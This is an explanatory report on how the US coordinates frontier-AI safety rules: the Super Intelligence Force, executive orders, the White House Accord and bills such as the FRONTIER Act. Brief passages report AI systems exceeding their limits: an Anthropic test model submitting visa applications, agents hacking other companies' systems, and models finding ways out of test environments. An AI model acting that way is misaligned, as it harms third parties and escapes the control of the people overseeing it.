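# Interagency task forces for frontier AI: how governments coordinate safety and security rules for the leading developers

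## What an interagency task force is, and why frontier AI led to one

An interagency task force is a body in which officials from several government agencies coordinate work that no single agency controls. Governments use them for problems such as terrorism and the screening of foreign investment. In recent years the United States has also used them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the few companies that build them. The best known is the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Donald Trump announced on 4 October 2026, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

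"Super intelligence" here is the Trump administration's term for artificial intelligence in general. AI researchers usually use it for hypothetical systems far beyond human ability. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the new term where the law allows. The order also told them to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

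### Agencies, commissions and interagency bodies

An agency is a government body with a defined job, a budget and legal powers, most of which come from the legislature. Most American agencies are part of a department whose head the president appoints and can dismiss. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, is part of the Department of Homeland Security. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and does much of the government's secret cyber work, is part of the Pentagon.

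An independent commission is an agency led by several members who serve fixed terms and make decisions together. In the classic design, the president cannot dismiss them merely because he dislikes their decisions, though Trump has contested that limit. Examples include the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer deception, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees financial markets.

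An interagency body usually has no comparable powers. Its members keep their posts in their home agencies, which retain their own budgets, staff and legal authority. The body adds regular meetings, a chair, a list of assignments and, if the president takes an interest, some pressure to finish them.

A regulator issues rules that bind companies, checks whether they comply and penalises those that don't, while a coordinator tries to make sure that the agencies with such powers share what they know and agree on who does what. A small example of a coordinator is the AI task force that the Justice Department created within its own ranks in the autumn of 2026. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a group that organises the department's civil and criminal cases involving AI, recommends priorities and "deconflicts" investigations,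 which means stopping two offices from interfering with each other on the same matter. The task force can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation or seek charges, but the prosecutors still bring the charges, under the same criminal law as before.

### Frontier models and frontier developers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable yet built. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI.

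The everyday definition of a frontier model is relative, so a model that meets it one year may no longer do so the next, as newer models are released. A government that wants to attach duties or privileges to frontier models therefore needs a fixed test. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains one. It defines a "covered frontier model" as a model whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. This category is narrower than the everyday one because the threshold concerns only hacking and related skills. A model could be the best in the world at biology and still fall outside it.

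The test for what counts as a frontier model was still unsettled three days before the order's 60-day deadline, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). Other open questions included the exact review process and whether the scheme was truly voluntary.

Frontier developers are easier to count than to define. On 3 December 2026, members of the Super Intelligence Force met the companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) names six: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials can try to settle things with six companies in a meeting, whereas a banking supervisor can't negotiate with each of the thousands of firms it watches. This is partly why the administration thought coordination could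 work without new law.

### Why one model strains the usual division of government

Most regulation is organized by how a technology is used. One agency supervises banks, another approves medical devices, another oversees power plants, and each examines a new technology when a firm in its field adopts it. This works reasonably well for ordinary software, because any harm tends to occur where the software is used.

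A frontier model exists long before any bank, hospital or utility uses it. The developer first trains it by adjusting a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Dangerous abilities can appear during training, including some the developer did not intend. The weights are then stored as files on the developer's computers. Anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its safeguards, so their security is a matter for counter-intelligence as much as for commercial law. Meanwhile, the developer's staff use the model, often to write code and run experiments for its successor.

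That last activity, internal use, is the hardest for an outside agency to see, since it involves no sale and no customer. Two proposals from late 2026 would address it. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require firms to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan was revising a bill called the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit duties for "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Neither proposal was law at the start of December 2026.

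*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's first case concerned a test model at Anthropic that had submitted visa applications. Such incidents don't fit neatly into existing agencies' responsibilities. An immigration office can reject a false application, but it has no particular expertise in investigating why a model under test was able to send one, or whether the developer's controls were adequate.

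A frontier model also raises questions for several agencies at once, and it can't be split into a cyber part and a biological part for separate offices to handle. The law firm WilmerHale points out in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that a model's ability to find software flaws is a significant help to defenders but endangers everyone they defend if it is misused. The NSA will want to know what a hostile state could do with the model, while CISA will want hospitals and utilities to patch the flaws before attackers exploit them. Biosecurity officials have a stake if the model can also give useful help with a pathogen. The FTC would be interested in misleading claims to consumers about the model's safety, and the Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology.

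Trump justified his June order by citing a need for "coordinated action across executive departments and agencies". He put three departments in charge of its section on frontier models and told them to consult three other offices. The Super Intelligence Force has a broader charter, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It is to examine risks in fields including finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services, biosecurity and the water supply.

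This argument is a good reason for people in government with more than one kind of expertise to examine a frontier model before release. It doesn't settle who they should be, since a single new agency with a broad staff would meet the same need. Sector regulators are also still needed. For example, bank supervisors would still be responsible for dealing with a bank that uses a model badly to decide on loans.

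Congress has the same problem, because its committees divide subjects much as the agencies do. When House Democrats considered a select panel on AI after winning the November 2026 elections, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions, according to press reports cited by Lau and colleagues.

### Advising, coordinating and making rules

Bodies called "task force" can have very different jobs, and the label alone tells a reader little. Three jobs matter here.

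Advising means studying a problem and recommending, in a non-binding report, what the president or prime minister should do. Much of the Super Intelligence Force's assignment is advisory. It has 120 days to produce findings on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. At its first official meeting, it commissioned a separate study from the president's council of science advisers. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the study is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with civilian uses as well as military or harmful ones), and "model control and accountability".

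Coordinating means arranging how agencies use powers they already have. Trump explicitly gave the task force this job when he announced it, and it reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) adds that the group is to consider how the government could respond better to AI incidents under its existing authorities.

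Making rules means setting requirements that others must obey or face a penalty. In Executive Order 14409, Trump instructed the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, to issue "Binding Operational Directives" on cyber defence, which bind federal agencies rather than AI companies. He asked for a voluntary framework for the companies, and added that nothing in that section of the order authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

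The Super Intelligence Force is not responsible for making rules. Stan notes that its first official meeting included no discussion of new laws or rules, citing a White House account that Bloomberg had reported. The task force can recommend that others make rules, and its charter reportedly covers whether AI laboratories should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

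In practice the boundary is less clear than these definitions suggest, because a coordinating body can gain influence from its member agencies' powers. In the week of that meeting, the task force's leaders warned AI companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", language typical of a regulator. The task force itself cannot impose fines, but one of the four officials behind the warning, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the FTC, which can investigate companies and take them to court.

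The meeting of 3 December had a similar result. The companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. A company that misses one of these dates breaks a promise to the White House, not a law. For one item, a board committee's review of compliance, the companies promised only to "aim" for the date.

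### From Executive Order 14110 to the Super Intelligence Force

The American arrangements came in six main steps.

- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, under which developers of the most powerful models had to report safety-test results to the government; Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.
- 20 November 2024: The Commerce Department announced the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which brought together officials from several departments to test models for dangers to national security.
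- June 2025: The Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, with its classified cyber threshold and its voluntary framework for giving the government early access to covered models.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported.
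- 4 October 2026: Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter on 15 October and, counting from that day, has until mid-February 2027 to report.

Trump spent most of 2025 removing constraints on AI developers, and WilmerHale called the June 2026 order "a notable turn" toward concern for safety and security. The firm attributes the change to the newest models, which could reportedly find and exploit software flaws at speeds nobody had seen before. The order also added classified evaluation by the national security agencies, which had not been part of Commerce's earlier testing agreements. However, the June framework and the September Accord are both voluntary, whereas Biden's reporting duty was mandatory for the companies it covered.

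### Three ways to organise the work

At the end of 2026, the United States used interagency coordination, in which agencies keep their separate powers and a joint body tries to align them. Critics doubt that this arrangement will last or be effective. Trahan, for example, objected that the Super Intelligence Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

Under sector-by-sector regulation, each existing regulator governs how firms use AI in its own field, and no special rules apply to AI developers. The United Kingdom has tended toward this approach, although it also has a government institute that tests frontier models.

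A single regulator would be one agency with its own legal power over frontier developers, from training onward. The closest existing example is the European Union's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that directly supervises providers of general-purpose models. American officials have not proposed an equivalent, but Clayton, who chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, has cited the risk-management models of the SEC and the Federal Reserve as guides for AI.

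Whether the rules are binding is separate from who administers them. Lawmakers from both parties back bills that would require frontier developers to adopt a risk framework, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Congress could have a new agency, an existing one or several agencies administer that requirement. The three arrangements can also overlap. For example, a single regulator would probably still need the NSA for classified cyber tests and have to coordinate with it.

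## How a coordinating body gets the power to bind companies

Under any of these arrangements, someone has to hold legal power over the companies. In the United States, that power comes almost entirely from laws that Congress passes. As head of the executive branch, the president can tell agencies what to work on, whom to consult and when to report, but he generally can't create a duty for a private company by order unless Congress has already authorized it.

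In 1952, President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize the country's steel mills to head off a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the classic case on the limits of presidential power, because no statute authorised the seizure. A president who wants to bind AI companies without a new law therefore needs an existing statute that authorises the action.

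### Statutes, rules and the agencies that make them

When Congress wants detailed rules for an industry, it usually sets out the broad duties in a statute and names an agency to fill in the rest. The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, and issues a final rule that responds to the main objections. This procedure, called notice-and-comment rulemaking, often takes more than a year. A company that dislikes the result can sue, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency went beyond its statute, skipped a required step or failed to explain its decision.

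An interagency task force has no role in this procedure unless Congress gives it one. Its members can agree on what a rule should contain, but the agency that Congress named still has to issue the rule and defend it in court.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court made it harder for agencies to read new powers into old statutes. For forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute as long as it was reasonable. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Congress can still give an agency discretion in plain terms, but few older statutes mention AI models. An agency that wants to regulate them under an older statute has to persuade a judge that its reading is the best one.

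The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) gave the president more control over the people who run federal agencies. In March 2025, Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The statute allowed him to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he claimed none of these. On 29 June 2026, six justices held that the restriction violated the separation of powers and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had upheld it. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes rules, investigates businesses and sues them, so its commissioners must answer to the president.

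The heads of most independent regulators can now lose their posts in the same way, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The Federal Reserve is the main exception. The justices did not decide its position in *Slaughter* but ruled on it the same day in *Trump v. Cook*.

The *Slaughter* ruling matters for the Super Intelligence Force because the FTC's chair is one of its leaders. Before the ruling, an FTC commissioner who ignored a White House task force had some legal protection against being fired. Now the president can replace him. But the FTC can still do only what its own statutes allow, and the ruling did not widen them. The president has firmer control over more agencies, but courts defer less to those agencies.

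### Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act

The main American attempt to bind frontier developers without new legislation was the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to collect information from companies.

Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. The companies had to report on:

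- their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things, and what the company had done to reduce the risks.

Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Anyone with a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second or more also had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would reach the general threshold for models in about twelve days.

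Biden set no security standard for the weights. A developer with poor security could have complied by describing its poor security accurately.

Biden was also cautious about the independent regulators, whose commissioners he could not then freely dismiss. The order's definition of "agency" excluded them, and he only "encouraged" them to help assess AI risks to critical infrastructure.

The Commerce Department first asked companies for reports directly, and in January 2024 the White House announced that the department was using the Defense Production Act to compel companies to report. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports. It took comments until October but had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Because there was no final rule to repeal, the reporting scheme ended with the order.

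No court ruled on whether the Act could support the scheme. A challenger would probably have argued that Congress wrote the Act to secure military supplies, not to supervise the safety of software. Commerce could have replied that it was only asking for information about an industry that national defence depends on. That answer seems fairly strong, but it would be much weaker if an order told companies how to secure their weights or when to release a model. The Act survived the revocation, so a later president could try again, although most of it lapses unless Congress periodically renews it.

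### Three committees that have a hold on companies

Some older interagency bodies have leverage over private firms. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. President Gerald Ford created it by executive order in 1975, but neither the committee nor the president had a general power to block deals until Congress gave one to the president in 1988. Congress wrote the committee into statute in 2007 and expanded its authority in 2018.

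The Treasury Secretary chairs CFIUS, and eight other departments and White House offices have a vote. The director of national intelligence, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, only gives CFIUS a threat assessment and does not vote.

A CFIUS case starts when the companies file a notice of their deal. The committee has 45 days to review it and another 45 to investigate if concerns remain, plus 15 more in extraordinary circumstances. Its members normally work by consensus. They can clear the deal, impose conditions or refer it to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it. A company that breaks its conditions faces a penalty of up to $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. In 2024, the committee disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile over unauthorised access to sensitive data.

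Courts can't review the president's decision to block a deal, but they can examine the procedure. In 2014, a federal appeals court ruled that a company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

Most CFIUS filings are voluntary. Companies still file because the government has the binding power to unwind an unreviewed deal years later, and it rarely reopens a deal that the committee has cleared.

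Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010, after the financial crisis, to bring the heads of the financial regulators together under the Treasury Secretary. The council can vote to put a large financial company that isn't a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve. Two-thirds of the council's ten voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, have to agree. The company can request a hearing within 30 days of receiving notice of the proposal. After the hearing the council has 60 days to decide, and the company then has 30 days to sue. The Federal Reserve, not the council, sets stricter requirements for the company and enforces them.

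The council designated four such companies (AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife), and none of the designations lasted. A federal judge threw out MetLife's in 2016, partly because the council had not considered what it would cost the company. By the end of 2018, the council had released the other three. Since *Slaughter*, a president can also expect to replace most of the council's voting members.

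The third body, Team Telecom, has the least power of its own. The Attorney General chairs it, and the other members are the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security. It advises the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) on licence applications from telecoms companies with foreign owners. Officials did this informally for years, until Trump gave the committee a fixed membership and deadlines in an executive order in April 2020. It has 120 days for an initial review and 90 more if a case needs closer study. If the members can't reach consensus, they vote.

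The FCC makes the final decision but gives great weight to the committee's advice on national security. It can also write the committee's conditions into a licence, so a company that breaks them risks losing its right to operate. In April 2020, executive agencies recommended that the FCC revoke the authorisations of China Telecom's American subsidiary. The FCC did so in October 2021, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2022.

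An executive order was enough to set up Team Telecom because Congress had already given the FCC the power to grant or refuse licences. Frontier developers need no comparable licence, and Trump's June 2026 order doesn't authorise one. The Super Intelligence Force could copy Team Telecom's procedures without help from Congress, but it would have no licensing agency to advise.

### The bills of 2026

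Several bills would fill that gap. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists sponsors from both parties, including Trahan. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors, according to Crowell & Moring.

The bill would give most of the power to one official in the Commerce Department, a new Under Secretary for AI Security. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duty, each of which adds to the one before:

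| Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for an annual independent audit; register with the Under Secretary |
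| Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Retain a licensed outside organisation to assess continuously whether they are controlling catastrophic risk adequately |

The maximum penalty for breaking these duties would be $1 million per violation per day. The US Attorney General and any state attorney general who opted in to the scheme could seek it in court.

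The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company, if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that the model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million per day, and wilful violations would also carry criminal liability.

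Developers could demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal district court in Washington. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds, so the NSA or the Super Intelligence Force would have to persuade the Secretary to act if either thought a model was about to cause a catastrophe.

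The libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that an administration could use broad shutdown powers like these to punish companies it dislikes or to censor models whose output offends it. Cato favours a clear numerical threshold for catastrophic risk and wants the government to defend any shutdown before a judge. The FRONTIER Act has such a threshold, but the Secretary could order a shutdown without first going to court, and the developer would have to comply while it challenged the order. This is a real drawback, but waiting for a court case might take too long if a model were already attacking computer systems.

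The implementing office is a more practical weakness. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that a single line in the definitions creates the Under Secretary's post. That official would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, license and oversee the outside assessors, and decide what counts as a substantial change to a model. The summary from Trahan's office has nine sections, and none of them covers staff or funding.

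Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, and the NSA would have 30 days to evaluate them, with a possible 30-day extension. A developer could generally release its model only after implementing the NSA's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

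This resembles Team Telecom, except that the security agency's recommendations would normally bind the company. Allowing release by default if the NSA is late protects developers from indefinite delay, but a dangerous model could then be released because the agency was understaffed.

Other proposals would put the power elsewhere. According to Crowell & Moring, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until the government establishes an agency to protect the public from AI risks. In the previous U.S. Congress, lawmakers had already proposed a dedicated AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing.

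The FRONTIER Act would let only the Commerce Department impose emergency restrictions on catastrophic-risk grounds, while the Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security a similar power. If Congress passed both bills without reconciling them, the two departments could dispute jurisdiction during an emergency.

The Senate was working on its own versions before the elections. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill in September. A few days later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a separate AI bill.

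### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. From January 2027 they will choose which bills get hearings and votes, and they will be able to subpoena companies and officials without the president's agreement.

Legislation gives a coordinating body the power to bind companies. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, which means at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House if every member voted. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry.

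National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* says gridlock is a real possibility, but that lawmakers could avoid it by settling on a bill with enough Republican support, such as the FRONTIER Act, or by attaching AI provisions to must-pass legislation, such as the annual defence bill. Any current bills that Congress hasn't passed before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so lawmakers will have to reintroduce them either way.

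The hardest disagreement may be over state law. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, a provision aimed at laws in California, New York and Illinois. Republicans and industry probably won't support a bill without some such limit. Most Democratic proposals treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed, and the elections strengthened supporters of that view. AP found no agreement on the issue in early December.

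The elections made a binding law more likely, though this bargain may now be harder to reach. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a group that supports mandatory audits, told AP that she was more optimistic about federal regulation than she had been a year earlier.

### One security rule, four routes

Suppose officials want every frontier developer to protect its model weights to a fixed standard, with strict limits on who can copy them and a yearly outside security test. They could try to achieve this in four ways.

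| Route | Who signs | How long it takes | Who can sue | What a new president inherits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Company executives, perhaps with the president | Weeks | Usually nobody over the broken promise itself; regulators or investors over misleading claims | Promises that companies can abandon |
| Order under an existing statute | The president, then the agency that holds the power | Months for information requests; often over a year for a rule | Companies, against the agency | An order he can revoke at once; any final rule stays until the agency repeals it |
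| Parallel agency rules | The head of each agency, or a majority of its commissioners | A year or more each, at different speeds | Companies, against each agency separately | Every final rule, until the agency that made it changes it |
| New statute | Congress and the president, unless Congress overrides a veto | Unpredictable, then 6 to 12 months under the FRONTIER Act's deadlines | Companies, against the rules; federal and state attorneys general, against companies | The statute, until Congress changes it |

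A pledge would be quickest, and six companies have already signed one, the White House Accord. But a precise public promise creates legal risk for the company that makes it. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that any commitments match what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A lawyer following that advice would probably prefer "appropriate security measures" to a list of specific controls, and that vagueness would make the standard much less useful.

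The president could revive the Biden administration's reporting duty by executive order and ask each developer how it protects its model weights. Officials would learn which companies were falling short, but they would need other legal authority to make them improve. The government could also write a security standard into its contracts with AI companies, though this would bind only the developers that wanted the work. Courts could also block such a requirement, as they blocked much of Biden's 2021 vaccine requirement for federal contractors.

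An interagency task force would have the most to do if agencies issued parallel rules. The FTC might treat weak security that harmed consumers as an unfair practice. The SEC could require listed companies to tell investors about serious breaches, and Commerce could use export controls to restrict transfers of model weights abroad. Each agency would cover only part of the problem, and an unlisted developer that kept its weights in the United States might escape both the SEC's and Commerce's rules. The task force could draft common language and align the timetables, but it couldn't stop a judge from striking down one agency's rule while the others survived.

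A statute could apply the whole standard to every developer at once, although the U.S. House bill leaves the details to the Commerce Department. The bill would require large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes cybersecurity for "nonpublic model weights". The Under Secretary would set the minimum requirements by notice and comment within 180 days of the law's passage, and existing large developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year of passage. If the bill became law in July 2027, the rules would be due in January 2028 and the frameworks in July 2028, six months before Trump's term ends.

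The next president could appoint people who disliked the standard, and they could propose a weaker one. But they would have to go through notice and comment again and defend the change in court. Until they finished, the old standard would stay in force, and state attorneys general who had opted in could sue companies that ignored it, even if federal officials had stopped enforcing it.

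## The Super Intelligence Force: members, mandate and working groups

The Trump administration took the quickest of these routes, the voluntary pledge. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days after he and the companies signed the White House Accord. The announcement surprised Congress and Silicon Valley. Four people from the technology industry told Politico that companies had received no general notice of it, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian article relaying Politico's reporting.

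### What the companies signed

The Accord also has a drier title, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan that keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation. As iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* lists the points, the companies promised to:

- adopt robust internal controls that monitor what their models can do;
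- set up internal teams for this work;
- work with independent outside auditors;
- form an independent committee to oversee the teams that run the controls.

Hacking was the immediate worry because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other companies' systems. In the Accord, the companies said they would work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the copy Trump posted online, which Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the executives also pledged to meet regularly to set best practices for the industry.

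Each company hires its own auditor. Listed companies also hire their own financial auditors, but those auditors work to common standards, and in 2002, after the Enron fraud, Congress created a board to inspect them. AI auditing has nothing comparable yet. The auditors are supposed to assess whether a model works as its designers intended, so their assessment depends heavily on how precisely the company has written down what it intended. If a developer never specified how its model should behave when it finds a way out of a test environment, the auditor has little to judge that behavior against.

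El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, according to coverage in The Next Web that Stan links to. Their absence is a significant gap because both companies develop their own models and rent out the computers on which other developers' models run.

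In July 2023, the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including Microsoft and Amazon. The companies promised, among other things, to protect unreleased model weights from theft. Press accounts of the four points in the 2026 Accord don't mention weights, but the Accord covers in more detail who inside a company checks the models and who oversees those checks.

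Trump calls the Accord "morally binding" and a "constitution" for companies that police their own technology, but it appears to have no legal force.

### The people

Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. He was previously the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan, a job he held after his time at the SEC. Congress created the director's post in 2004, after the September 11 attacks exposed poor cooperation between the intelligence agencies. Most of those agencies belong to other departments, notably the Pentagon, so the director spends much of his time coordinating organisations he doesn't command. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that officials expect Clayton to do something similar for AI policy.

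Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes the careers of his three vice chairs. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, was previously solicitor general of Virginia and chief counsel to Senator Mitch McConnell. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, was Uber's chief business officer from 2013 to 2017. Scott Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, roughly the federal government's human resources department. He was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with more than $45 billion under management.

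The other members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Hindustan Times reported. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The NSA and the Department of Health and Human Services have officials on the Force as well. Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, is closely involved in its work.

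Two outsiders advise the force: Condoleezza Rice, secretary of state under President George W. Bush, on national security, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the Trump administration's AI czar until March 2026, on technology.

Whether Rice and Sacks count as members affects how open the Force has to be. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, most committees that include outsiders and advise the president have to announce their meetings, admit the public and release their papers. Committees made up only of full-time federal officials are exempt. In 2005, in a case over Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, a federal appeals court held that outsiders who take part don't count as members unless they have a vote or a veto. If Rice and Sacks only advise, the Force can probably meet in private. That would make it easier to discuss classified threats, but harder for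 outsiders to judge how much influence the two advisers have.

The officials disagree about regulation. Curi reports that Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the Commerce Department's voluntary model reviews. Michael and Sacks are warier because they fear new rules would slow development or reduce competition among frontier companies. Kupor told her there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else, though he conceded that everything in Washington is political.

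### The charter

The *Wall Street Journal* first reported details of the charter. Politico obtained a copy, and three people familiar with the discussions confirmed it was authentic. These reports seem to predate the charter's formal adoption on 15 October, so the final wording may differ.

According to N1's account of the text, the Force has three main tasks. It must identify measures that would better prepare the government and private companies to respond to threats to the country. It must review how AI laboratories currently notify the government of security breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of bypassing a model's safeguards), and recommend how the government could respond better. It must also write a report on the risks of AI, covering cybersecurity, possible threats to civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of regulating too much.

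That last item shows the administration's reservations about the whole subject, but it is a fair question for this kind of report. Standards for advanced models could prove more important. A White House report that named specific standards would give Congress or an agency a starting point.

Under the charter, the laboratories are ultimately responsible for the risks their models amplify, while the federal government is to understand the change under way and enforce the country's laws. This wording suits an administration that wants to rely on existing law, though Clayton has left some room for new legislation. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that the Force would review current law and explore what steps Congress might take, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*.

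The Force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027 if they run from the adoption of the charter. Wiles can extend the Force or transfer its functions to another agency. A transfer would be legally simple because the Force has no statutory powers to pass on. The new host would take over its papers, contacts and unfinished assignments, but it might not receive the attention of the president's chief of staff, which gives these assignments most of their influence.

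### The working groups

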